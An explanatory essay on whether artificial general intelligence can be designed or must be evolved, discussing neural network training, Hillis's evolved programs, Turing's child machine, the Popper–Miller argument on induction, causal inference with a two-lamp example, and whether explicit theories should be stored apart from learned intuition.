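# Can artificial general intelligence be designed, or must it be evolved? Explanatory knowledge, intuitive knowledge and the two routes

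## What would it mean to design a general intelligence, or to evolve one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. There are two broad routes to building one. On the design route, people build it from parts whose roles they chose and understand, as they would a bridge. On the evolutionary route, people set up a search that varies candidates and keeps the better ones, and they accept the result even if no one can explain how it works. The argument between the two is nearly as old as the computer, and a recent form of it concerns knowledge. Some people think engineers could build a general intelligence by deliberately keeping its explicit theories in one part of the machine and its learned hunches in another. Others expect general intelligence to come out of a blind search, or out of training, without anyone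 arranging its contents.

### Networks, training and simulated evolution

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely copied from nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function f to the sum and passes on the result. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). The function f might, for instance, give 1 when the sum reaches a threshold and 0 when it doesn't. If a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1, it computes "or" with a threshold of 1 and "and" with a threshold of 2. A unit with a negative weight can compute "not", and enough of these units wired together can compute any logical function. The wiring and weights determine which function the network computes.

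Developers set the billions of weights in a large neural network by gradient descent rather than by hand. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error E, and works out how E would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, so that the new weight is w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this process an enormous number of times. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a big neural network trained by gradient descent to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast quantity of text. Its developers then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

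An evolutionary algorithm copies candidates with random changes and keeps those that score best, without any such calculation of direction. In *Close to the Singularity* (1995), W. Daniel Hillis, a computer engineer who cofounded Thinking Machines, a maker of very large parallel computers, described evolving a program to put words in alphabetical order. He started by running a hundred million random sequences of instructions. None could alphabetise, but one might by luck put two words in the right order. The computer kept the best tenth, deleted the rest, and bred the survivors by swapping chunks of program between pairs and adding a few random mutations. Each generation took some milliseconds. After many thousands of generations, Hillis had a program that sorted perfectly, but he couldn't tell how it worked from reading its instructions.

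### Two kinds of knowledge

A ten-year-old can run to the spot where a thrown ball is coming down and catch it without being able to explain how. A physics student, who may be hopeless at catching, knows that a ball released from rest falls d = ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g is about 9.8, so it falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 in two.

The child has intuitive knowledge, which consists of learned patterns that guide prediction or action without anyone stating them. A neural network's weights hold knowledge of this sort. Explanatory knowledge consists of explicit theories that explain observations by their causes and that people can criticise and refute. The formula on its own only summarises how things fall. It becomes part of an explanation when the student adds that the Earth's gravity pulls on the ball and that air resists its motion. This explains why a feather doesn't follow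 the formula. It also lets the student work out that on the Moon, where g is about 1.6, the ball will fall only 0.8 metres in the first second, whereas the child would have to go there and practise. A single well-checked fall at the wrong speed in a vacuum would count against the student's theory, but a dropped catch doesn't refute any theory.

Most real tasks use both explanatory and intuitive knowledge. Nancy Lynch (2022), in *Symbolic Knowledge Structures and Intuitive Knowledge Structures*, gives the example of someone laying out a plumbing system, who knows by feel roughly how fast water should run through a pipe but has to calculate the angles that will produce that speed. Lynch, a computer scientist at MIT, speculates that the brain keeps symbolic and intuitive knowledge in separate but closely connected networks. On her account, nearly all animals have the intuitive network, which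 can run on unreliable neurons because it only follows associations, while the symbolic network needs reliable neurons and is mostly human. Her symbolic knowledge is a wider category than explanatory knowledge, since it includes facts that explain nothing, such as the order of the Greek alphabet.

Three older distinctions resemble this one but don't match it. Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), separated knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. The catcher's knowledge is knowing-how and the student's is knowing-that, but knowing-that also includes having memorised a telephone number, so explanatory knowledge is only a small part of it. Ryle also argued that acting intelligently can't always require consulting a rule first. A person can consult a rule well or badly, so doing it well would require consulting another rule, and so on without end. By the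 same argument, a machine that contained only theories could never use one.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but cannot put into words. His usual example was recognizing a face. Tacit knowledge is nearly the same as intuitive knowledge. But Polanyi thought explicit knowledge always depends on tacit knowledge, because a formula is useless to someone who lacks the skill to apply it. If he was right, engineers can still build a separate part of a machine to hold theories, but that part will not work without tacit knowledge.

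The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) describes two systems, one quick and automatic, the other slow and effortful. Lynch borrows his phrase "fast thinking" for recognition and association in her intuitive network. The phrase fits only loosely, because Kahneman was classifying ways of thinking, while the explanatory–intuitive distinction separates kinds of knowledge. Explanatory knowledge can be used quickly, as when a physicist recalls d = ½gt² without effort, and intuitive knowledge can be used slowly, as when a wine taster deliberates for an hour over a judgement that never becomes a theory.

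### Does the maker have to understand the product?

Alan Turing (1950) estimated how long it would take to program a machine by hand to pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the machine would need at most about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, and he himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty programmers working every day could finish in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

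His method was to program a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. Nobody would get it right first time, so the experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing pointed out the likeness to evolution and matched up the parts:

- the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material;
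- changes to the child machine correspond to mutations;
- the judgement of the experimenter corresponds to natural selection.

He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent observer can often spot one sooner. The experimenter also does not have to wait for random mutations, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

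The second reason is the stronger of the two, but it holds only if somebody can trace the cause. Yet Turing also wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. The two remarks are compatible because the first is about the child program, which the experimenter understands or hopes to understand, and the second is about what the machine has become after its lessons. Turing thought the teacher's ignorance would be greatest late in the education of a machine whose starting design was well tried.

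Turing left open how much to put into the child program. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, with a store full of propositions that the machine labels as established facts, conjectures, proved theorems or statements by an authority. The second option is an early sketch of a machine with a separate place for explicit knowledge.

Forty-odd years later Hillis had tried engineering and lost faith in it. He still thought people could in principle engineer every piece of a mind, but he estimated that it would take three hundred years. Engineers manage complexity by dividing the work. One team takes vision and another takes grammar, and the vision team then splits its part into depth and colour and hands those on. Tens of thousands of people would each build a module, having agreed on the interfaces beforehand. This only works if the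 system divides cleanly into modules, and Hillis saw every reason to believe the brain doesn't. "We will not engineer an artificial intelligence," he predicted in his 1998 book *The Pattern on the Stone*, as quoted in Ethan Petuchowski's *A Pattern in the Stone* (2015). He expected that people would instead arrange the right conditions and an intelligence would emerge, as when someone bakes a cake or grows a garden.

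His second complaint was about fragility. Book Summaries' online digest of *The Pattern on the Stone* retells his example of a long-distance telephone network in the eastern United States that failed for hours although all its hardware was working. Two versions of the software, at different switching stations, had interacted in a way nobody foresaw. Brains, by contrast, mostly keep working even though they lose neurons all the time.

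The evidence that evolution can do better was the sorting program, but it is weaker than the forecast requires. In 1995 Hillis described the evolved sorter as much more efficient than anything he could have written by hand. According to the Book Summaries digest of the book, his evolved programs were slightly faster than the standard algorithms the book describes. In another experiment, he bred for short programs, and the winner came close to the best human ones but did not match them. Sorting also suits evolution unusually well, because a computer can instantly check whether a list is in order. There is no comparable test for whether a program is slightly more generally intelligent than its parent. Hillis planned to work in stages over decades, evolving something like an insect in a simple simulated world and then, in richer worlds, something like a frog, a mouse and a primate. Once a machine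 could understand language, people would teach it as they teach a child, which is roughly where Turing's programme begins.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, held a similar view of the mind as a heap of interdependent parts in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), but drew the opposite conclusion. Natural selection has no foresight, so it can establish a new part only if that part is immediately advantageous given what the population already has. If an eye needed five independent genes, each present in a fifth of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would have all five and benefit from the whole eye. A human designer can plan all five and put them in at once. Yudkowsky therefore expected a designed AI to start as a crude but complete set of parts that already work together, whereas the human line accumulated a great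 deal of specialised machinery before it developed general intelligence.

Hillis and Yudkowsky agree that the parts of a mind interact heavily. They disagree about whether people can understand the interactions well enough to plan them, and neither had evidence that settles it. John Wentworth made a point that counts against Hillis in the comments on a transcript of *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they*, a 2013 talk by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He noted that evolved things are more modular than people tend to assume. A single mutation can put legs on a fly's head where its antennae should be, which would hardly be possible if "leg" were not something like a self-contained unit. If evolution also produces modules, the fact that brains evolved is weak evidence that they can't be divided into modules.

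Dennett opened that talk with what he called competence without comprehension, an idea he had set out earlier in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009). The title comes from Robert MacKenzie, a critic who protested in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett replies that this is exactly right. The larva of the caddis fly catches food from running water with a sieve whose features closely resemble those of a lobster trap. People worked out the reasons for the trap's features and wrote them in a patent application. The sieve's features have equally good reasons, but neither the larva nor anything that shaped it had them in mind. Dennett then compares Turing with Darwin. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job for people who understood arithmetic, and Turing showed that a machine could do the work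 without knowing what arithmetic is.

In Darwin's case the maker lacks comprehension, whereas in Turing's the product lacks it. Whether an intelligence is designed or evolved is a question about its maker, while whether its knowledge is explanatory or intuitive is a question about the finished machine, and answering one does not answer the other. Natural selection comprehends nothing, yet it produced physicists. Engineers can understand every circuit in a pocket calculator, yet the calculator has no grasp of numbers. So an evolved intelligence might well hold explicit theories, and a carefully engineered one might hold none.

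Dennett doesn't treat comprehension as all or nothing, either. He thinks that as a machine becomes more competent, it becomes less convincing to insist that it has no comprehension. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that human designers have an advantage over evolution, because they can imagine a better design and find a way to reach it even when the designs in between are worse. But he adds that designers with this ability appeared very late and were themselves a product of blind evolution.

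### The choice comes up at three levels

So far "design" and "evolve" have applied to whole machines. In practice, people choose between the two separately for the learning algorithm, the architecture and the knowledge itself. The learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system turns experience into knowledge or skill. The architecture is the system's parts, how they connect and what passes between them.

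| | Learning algorithm | Architecture | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program of hand-written rules | Usually none | People designed it | People wrote it in |
| Turing's child machine | People, by trial and judgement | People, by trial and judgement | Teaching and other experience |
| Large language model | People devised it | People devised it, with much trial | Training on text and feedback |
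| Human brain | Natural selection | Natural selection | Learning, much of it from other people, on top of inborn tendencies |

Today's language models fall between design and evolution. People devised gradient descent and the transformer, the network layout that most of these models use. Training produced the knowledge, and no programmer wrote what a model knows about chemistry or French grammar into its weights. People who call a language model designed are thinking of the first two columns, while those who call it grown are thinking of the last.

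Even within a column, the answer is rarely purely design or purely evolution. Developers settle many details of an architecture by training several variants and keeping whichever scores best, often with only a rough idea of why it did better. They are doing the job of Turing's experimenter, who selects among variants in place of natural selection. Hillis made the same observation in 2016, in Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, about a program that played the board game Go. He said that a human had fiddled with the number of layers and the number of examples, and learning had done the rest. He declined to call the fiddling engineering. Evolution had done that part of the job in humans, and he wanted it to do so again inside the computer.

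Gradient descent is also a mixed case. Like evolution, it improves a candidate by many small steps and produces something nobody planned in detail. But its steps aren't blind, because the computer calculates which direction reduces the error before taking each one. How far training counts as evolution depends on which of these features matters for the argument. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, compares the genome to the code that people write. In his analogy, evolution corresponds to the development of the learning algorithm, and training corresponds to a single lifetime.

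The proposal to keep explanatory and intuitive knowledge apart is about architecture. *A design concept for superintelligent machines*, a post by a physician with some background in philosophy and physics, draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science to argue that present AI models lack discrete statements of theory and that a general intelligence will need a world model (the part of a system that represents how the world works) made of them. The post doesn't suggest that people write all these statements by hand, and in its toy example a language model helps generate them. People would design the place where theories go and the rules for testing them against observation. The theories could still come from guessing and discarding, which looks much like variation and selection.

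## Why might a general intelligence need explanatory knowledge kept apart from intuition?

The physician who proposed a world model made of discrete statements of theory had a philosophical reason for it, and other admirers of Popper have offered related ones. Combined, their reasons make an argument in six steps:

1. A general intelligence has to produce new explanations.
2. An explanation goes beyond the observations it explains. Observations can contradict this extra content but can't support it.
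3. Today's AI models get their knowledge by generalising from observations, and they hold it as a continuous mass of weights instead of separate statements.
4. No observation can contradict a mass of weights, so these models contain nothing that works as a theory under test.
5. A general intelligence therefore needs explicit theories that observations can rule out.
6. It also needs to keep those theories in a part of their own.

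The claim that a general intelligence must produce explanations is hard to dispute, since it would do everything scientists do. The claims about how observations bear on a theory and about what a trained network contains are far more doubtful. Someone could also accept that a general intelligence needs explicit theories without thinking that these must be kept apart from intuitive knowledge.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

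The physicist David Deutsch, a prominent defender of Popper, holds that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he compares two explanations of winter. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is away in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in another god with another motive and get the same winters. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted by about 23 degrees, so each hemisphere gets stronger sunlight for half of the year. Nobody can change the tilt much without getting the seasons wrong somewhere. A Greek farmer's weather records would have fitted both explanations equally well, but only the modern one implies that July is winter in Australia.

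*The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019), an essay by a follower of Deutsch, quotes his objections to induction, the supposed process of getting theories by generalising from repeated experience. He argues that most theories aren't about experiences. Astrophysicists want to know what stars are made of and why they shine, and what people see in the sky is only a consequence. Science also predicts events unlike any that came before, such as the first nuclear explosion in 1945, which physicists had predicted accurately. Even the sunrise, the standard example of induction, can come every ninety minutes for someone in orbit, and people knew this from theory long before anyone went there.

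This is a good argument that explanations can achieve things that extending a trend can't. It doesn't obviously rule out trained networks, because it is about what theories contain, and a network might conceivably come to contain a theory.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) builds its definitions on Deutsch's account. Knowledge is information that helps cause its own persistence, so the contents of DNA count. Explanatory knowledge is the part that comes from guessing and correcting errors, supports reasoning about what would happen if something changed, and accounts for observations by unseen mechanisms. Intelligence is how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, and an AGI is a non-biological system that can create and improve such knowledge without limit. By these definitions, natural selection creates knowledge but has no intelligence, and many current AI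 systems have "high competence but low intelligence".

Thomas presents the definitions as conventions, which is fair, but they make the first step of the argument true by definition. A machine that did every existing human job without ever creating an explanation would not count as AGI under them. On the more usual definition, an AGI needs to create explanations only if its work requires it. It probably does, because replacing a theoretical physicist would require coming up with theories.

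Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, because a computer can simulate any physical process and a brain is a physical object. He thinks nobody can write the program yet because nobody knows how people create explanations, and that faster computers won't fill this gap in philosophy. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* concludes that developers should work from the top down, starting with a theory of how minds create knowledge, but concedes that the existing theory isn't yet good enough to build from. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that no machine could be partly an AGI, because a creator of knowledge can't be partly universal. On this view, a dog's brain is a universal computer, so the right program would turn the dog into a person.

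Even if all this is right, it doesn't follow that engineers need the theory before they can build the machine, since natural selection produced general intelligence without any theory.

Popper's followers also disagree about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The 2019 essay argues that deep learning will never lead to AGI because it generalises from patterns in data, whereas Popper called for guesses and criticism. Nielson and Elton (2021) start from the same philosophy but argue in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* that the training procedure does involve guesses and criticism. They count both gradient descent and the developers' trials of different settings as variation and selection, since they don't require the variations to be random.

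However, they think trained models are usually predictive rules of thumb and seldom explanations. For example, a seemingly valid random sample of swans in sixteenth-century Europe would have been 100 per cent white, but nobody could have used it to predict the black swans of Australia without already having the theory that location matters.

### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper and Miller (1983) tried to prove that observations can't support a theory in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, published in *Nature*.

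Let p(h) be the probability of a hypothesis h before some evidence e comes in, and p(h|e) its probability afterwards. The support that e gives to h is the change:

s(h,e) = p(h|e) − p(h).

Bayesians, who measure the credibility of theories by probabilities and revise those probabilities as evidence arrives, normally say that e supports h when this number is positive. Popper and Miller split h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not-e". Together these imply h, because "h or not-e" leaves only h if e is true, and "h or e" leaves only h if e is false. Each statement also follows from h, so the pair is equivalent to h.

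Now "h or e" follows from e by logic alone. Its probability rises to 1 once e is known, so its support is 1 − p(h or e), which is never negative. Popper and Miller took "h or not-e" to be everything in h that goes beyond e. Once e is known, this statement is true exactly when h is, so its probability is p(h|e). Beforehand it could only have been false if e was true and h false, which had probability p(e)(1 − p(h|e)). Its support is therefore

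p(h|e) − [1 − p(e)(1 − p(h|e))] = −(1 − p(h|e))(1 − p(e)).

Neither bracket on the right can be negative, so the support is never positive. The supports of the two statements also add up to the support of h. At least one of "h or e" and "h or not-e" is always true, so their probabilities sum to p(h) + 1 before the evidence and p(h|e) + 1 after it. Subtracting the first sum from the second cancels the 1s and leaves the support of h.

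For example, let h be "a fair die lands on two" and e be "it lands on an even number". Learning e raises the probability of h from 1/6 to 1/3, so the support is 1/6. Since two is even, "h or e" is the same as e, and its probability rises from 1/2 to 1, a gain of 1/2. "h or not e" means "two or odd", which covers four of the six faces, and its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3, a loss of 1/3. The two changes add up to the support for h, since 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

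Popper and Miller concluded that all the gain comes from the part of the hypothesis that the evidence already implies, and that the evidence counts against the rest. They called the result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability". Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) quote this with some sympathy in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*.

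### Does "two or odd" go beyond "even"?

The algebra is undisputed, but Richard Jeffrey denied in 1984 that "h or not-e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Isaac Levi pointed out in the same issue of *Nature* that a hypothesis can be split in other ways. The die example shows how much the choice of split matters. Each statement in this table, when combined by "and" with a suitable statement that follows from "even", is equivalent to "two", and the supports of each pair add up to 1/6.

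| What is left of "two" beyond "even" | Probability before | Probability after "even" | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or any odd number (Popper and Miller's choice) | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Two, three or five | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| Two or three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Two | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |

All four statements give the same information to someone who already knows that the number is even, yet the support for them ranges from negative to positive. Popper and Miller chose the weakest statement that implies the hypothesis when combined with the evidence. But that statement leaves out most of what the hypothesis adds to the evidence, as Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* explains. Many consequences of h, including "two or three" and "two" itself, follow only from both halves of the split together. Popper and Miller accepted these facts in 1987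 and challenged their critics to define the excess content better, which at least two critics tried to do. Intellectual Mathematics quotes a 1994 judgement by the philosophers Colin Howson and Allan Franklin that people had "almost uniformly rejected" identifying the excess content with Popper and Miller's statement.

The other half of the split has problems too. The statistician I. J. Good found it suspicious that some "part" of a hypothesis always follows from the evidence, even when the evidence refutes the hypothesis. If the hypothesis about a roll of a fair die is "three" and the evidence is "even", the probability of "three or even" rises by 1/3. B. Townsend pointed out in 1989 that anyone who calls this gain deductive support has to say, absurdly, that "even" deductively supports "three".

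Perhaps the neatest objection is Ellery Eells's, in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988). He compared two cases with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence but different starting probabilities. In one, the supports of the two parts are 0.3 and −0.2, so the evidence favours the hypothesis by 0.1. In the other they are 0.1 and −0.2, so the evidence counts against it by 0.1. If the positive number measured purely deductive support, it should be the same in both cases, because the deductions are the same and a deduction either guarantees its conclusion or doesn't. Eells concluded that the number partly measures induction.

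Michael Redhead noticed in 1985 that the proof involves a known oddity of this measure of support: evidence can support a hypothesis while counting against something that follows from it. For example, learning that a die has landed on an even number makes "two" more likely and "two or odd" less likely, even though "two or odd" follows from "two". A statistician's post, *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022), takes this further. If support is additive, and the part of a hypothesis that follows from the evidence gets more support than the whole, then the remaining part must get negative support by subtraction, however support is defined, which makes the theorem look less damaging.

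Another of Popper's results is simpler and more useful for machine learning. If two theories both imply the evidence, the evidence multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Martin and colleagues adapt one of his examples to the city of Raleigh, North Carolina. One theory is that all swans are white, and the other is that they are all black except in Raleigh, where they are white. If someone starts out thinking one theory twice as likely as the other, seeing a million white swans in Raleigh won't change that. *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) concludes from this that probabilistic induction is impossible. That is too strong, since the same swans count heavily against any theory on which Raleigh's swans are mixed. But something other than the existing data has to decide between theories that fit it equally well, such as a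 prior preference, a criticism of the Raleigh theory for being easy to vary, or observations of swans in another city.

### Evidence can count against a theory by degrees

The physician's proposal relies on a binary test, in which a theory is either compatible with an observation or not. A commenter on the post objected that Bayesians can lower a theory's probability without taking it to zero, and that refutation is a special case of this. Suppose two theories about a coin start out equally likely, one that it is fair and the other that it has a 90% chance of landing heads. A single tail lowers the probability that the coin is biased from 1/2 to 1/6, but neither that tail nor any finite run of tosses contradicts either theory. Much of science consists of theories like these, so a machine that could only sort theories into compatible and incompatible would be bad at much of science.

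The objection also weakens the claim that observations can't contradict a mass of weights. Language models learn from a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, so observations count against the network throughout training. But the penalty doesn't identify which belief was wrong, and this is a better argument for explicit theories than any theorem about probability.

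The physician replied to the critics that no one had yet persuasively rebutted Popper. But it is hard to see what the Popper–Miller theorem could imply about how to build a machine. The theorem concerns the probabilities of hypotheses, whereas ordinary training assigns no probabilities to theories. More importantly, it would apply equally to theories in a separate store, because if observations can never support what a theory adds to them, that is true whether the theory is in a list of formal statements or spread over a billion weights.

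Another commenter asked how AI models can work by induction if induction is impossible. The physician answered that the models' knowledge comes from "a kind of induction", meaning a generalisation of observations. Networks evidently do generalise from examples to new cases, and nobody has proved that kind of induction impossible. Induction can also mean a logical guarantee that evidence supports conclusions beyond it, but networks don't need that guarantee.

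Gelman and Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), allow that one can call statistical inference inductive, but only in the sense that its conclusions follow deductively from the assumptions in the statistical model. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) connects this with Popper through guarantees about a predictor's future accuracy that depend on its past performance and on how falsifiable the theory behind it is. Roughly, past success is better evidence of future accuracy if many other possible results would have contradicted the theory. Such guarantees still depend on assumptions, for example that new cases resemble the old ones in the relevant way.

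In *Machine Guessing*, Miller says learning machines may be "an impressive engineering feat" but are "devoid of methodological significance". He argues that any experience can be generalised in countless ways, so a machine that generalises in a particular way is applying a procedure that somebody guessed would suit the task. This seems right, and it makes the theorem even less useful as an objection to neural networks. If all knowledge begins with guesses, a network's built-in tendencies are guesses too, and they may be good ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that machine learning's success hasn't solved the philosophical problem of induction, but has shown that inductive procedures can produce models with a lot of predictive power.

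Some people who take the theorem seriously still want degrees of evidence. Under ordinary probability, someone can reach high confidence by joining many unlikely hypotheses with "or", because their probabilities add up. Martin and colleagues prevent this by replacing probability with possibility, where an either–or statement is only as possible as its most possible alternative. Their framework still measures how evidence bears on a hypothesis, so it gives no reason to limit a machine to yes-or-no judgments.

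### Two worlds with the same data

A stronger argument for explanatory knowledge concerns causes. Two lamps, X and Y, can illustrate it. Each is on or off in any given minute. In one world, a fair coin determines whether X is on, and Y copies X 90 per cent of the time. In the other, the coin determines whether Y is on, and X copies Y 90 per cent of the time. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who worked out much of the mathematics of causation, uses do(X=1) to mean that someone switches X on, overriding whatever normally controls it.

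| | X is the coin, Y copies it | Y is the coin, X copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both lamps off | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only X on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only Y on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1): Y is on when X happens to be on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=1)): Y is on when someone switches X on | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Someone who only watches the lamps will collect the same statistics in both worlds, however long they watch. But if they switch X on, Y will follow nine times in ten in one world and half the time in the other. A formula that takes only the statistics as input will give the same answer in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one. As with counting swans in Raleigh, both theories give the observations the same probability, so the observations can't distinguish between them.

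Thomas uses this standard result against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Its proponents observe that large networks tend to represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, and suggest that the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Thomas replies that networks could learn exactly the same associations and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone intervened. He is right if the networks learn only from observation and have no causal assumptions built in.

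However, the result applies to every passive observer, including a person or a machine with a well-organised store of theories. Such a machine could write down both "Y copies X" and "X copies Y" and recognise that they make different predictions about a switch. That is an advantage, because it would know what experiment to do, but it couldn't tell from watching which theory was true. The example also leaves out information that real observers often have, such as timing. If X regularly lit up a second before Y, that would suggest Y was the copy, although a hidden cause driving both lamps could produce the same delay.

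A learner that can act can easily test the two theories by switching X on ten times. If Y comes on nine times, that result is about forty times as likely when Y copies X (probability 0.387) as when Y is the coin (0.0098). The ten trials don't refute either theory outright, but they settle the matter by the usual standards. A neural network that controls the switch can collect this evidence as well as any other learner.

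Reading is a less obvious way to tell the two worlds apart. A language model resembles a passive observer because it trains on a fixed body of text, but much of that text describes what happened when people did things. Text about the lamps would include reports such as "we switched X on and Y stayed off", which would be far more common in one world than in the other, so the model's data would differ between them. The model could learn about causes without running the studies itself, as most people learn that smoking causes cancer. For questions that nobody has investigated, it would have to infer the answer from what it knew about similar cases or get somebody to do the experiment.

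In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch argues that language models learn by variational induction, meaning that training identifies, across an enormous range of contexts, which changes in the earlier words make a difference to the next word and which don't. He notes that experimenters use the same logic when they vary one circumstance at a time. This similarity helps to explain why training needs so much varied text. But an experimenter chooses what to vary and removes the usual causes of that variation, whereas the words in a text vary together for many reasons. So when the subject is the world rather than the text, a model is in the same position as the person watching the lamps, except where the text reports an experiment.

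Some evidence suggests that an AI system can predict another system's behavior well without understanding how that system works. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a test of predictive AI systems on examples of varying complexity. In the simplest examples, the AI systems arrived at a realistic model of what they were predicting, but this ability faded quickly as the examples became more complex. This supports the view that engineers can't count on prediction alone to produce explanatory knowledge, although training did produce some in the simplest examples.

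### Is the space of possible theories fixed?

Thomas also objects to training because it can't enlarge a learner's hypothesis space, the set of all the theories or functions the learner can represent. A program that fits straight lines to data can adjust the slope and height of the line, but no amount of data will make it draw a curve. He thinks language models have the same limitation, though their hypothesis space is larger. Once developers have fixed the architecture, the vocabulary and the maximum length of text, they have fixed the set of functions that any setting of the weights could produce. Training selects a function from this set, and sampling the model's answers differently or giving it longer to answer doesn't enlarge the set. Thomas calls errors "unreachable" if the model could correct them only with a hypothesis outside the set.

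This is mathematically correct, but whether it matters depends on what lies outside the set, and very little seems to for a model that can write and run programs. Suppose someone gives a language model a table of a planet's positions and access to a computer. The model writes and runs a program in which only the sun pulls on the planet, and finds that the predicted path doesn't match the recorded positions. It then adds another body that nobody has seen, tries various masses and orbits, and keeps a version that fits. The table has no column for this body. The model has introduced a new variable and a new mechanism, as Thomas requires of a general intelligence, without any change to its weights.

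Thomas could reply that engineers enlarged the space when they connected the computer, since he counts outside memory and added modules as changes of this kind. That is reasonable, but they only had to do it once. A general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory, so the model can then test any theory that somebody could write as a program. He could also say, correctly, that the programs were within the model's reach from the start, as strings of text, but this shows how little the boundary excludes. GPT-2, an early language model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, which allows about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ different texts of a thousand pieces each. Human brains also have fixed limits, and people extend them with paper, notation and instruments.

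*The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* even supplies an argument against Thomas here. According to that post, universality is easy to achieve, which is why washing machines contain general-purpose chips. If so, it should also be easy to give a neural network a universal language for its theories.

Two difficulties remain. A language model's errors in use don't normally change its weights, so the lessons are lost unless the model records them or its developers retrain it. Being able to express a theory also doesn't help if the model would never come up with it. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports an argument of this kind by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Einstein described discovery as a cycle in which experience prompts an intuitive leap to axioms, and logic then derives testable consequences from them. Zahavy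 thinks language models lack the leap. His claim is about search, so experiments can settle it but the definition of a hypothesis space can't. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics, which makes it hard to maintain that they can't find anything new.

Thomas also suspects that much of models' apparent insight comes from the people who use them. The user proposes ideas, spots mistakes, steers the conversation and publishes only the successful attempts, while the model's weights don't change. This is a sensible warning about impressive transcripts, but it applies less when an agent writes a program, runs it and revises it for hours with nobody steering.

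### Theories may not need a part of their own

These arguments give little reason to keep explanatory knowledge apart from intuition. The two lamps example shows that a general intelligence needs causal knowledge it can't get by watching. Deutsch's examples show that it also needs theories with consequences far from anything in its experience. A machine could meet both needs with its theories and intuitions thoroughly mixed, as people may largely do.

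Thomas comes closest to an argument about architecture. A network trained on a new task often loses skills it had before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. He blames ordinary training for scattering a single concept over disconnected fragments and letting unrelated skills share the same weights, so that a change made for one purpose damages another. He would like each capability to be stored in one place, where a learner can change it without disturbing the rest. But the boundaries he wants separate causal mechanisms from each other, so that someone could replace the mechanism that controls lamp X without changing the one that controls lamp Y. He doesn't ask for explicit theories to be kept apart from intuition.

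Keeping explanatory knowledge apart from intuition might even do harm. In Einstein's cycle, the step from experience to axioms is intuitive, and only the step from axioms to predictions is logical, so a machine that kept its theories well away from its learned patterns would have trouble forming new theories. The physician's toy example avoids this problem by having a language model propose the formal statements, which implies that the two kinds of knowledge have to interact constantly.

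The best reason to keep explanatory knowledge apart from intuition is that it makes mistaken beliefs easier to find. When a network's prediction fails, training adjusts a vast number of weights, and nobody can point to the belief that was mistaken. When a prediction from explicit theories fails, a person or a machine can examine the statements one at a time, though this can be hard because any of them may be wrong. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and astronomers had to choose between revising Newton's law of gravity and revising their list of planets. They kept the law, added a planet and found Neptune. Later they tried adding a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but this time Newton's law was wrong. They could revise either the law or the list while keeping the other only because the two were separate statements.

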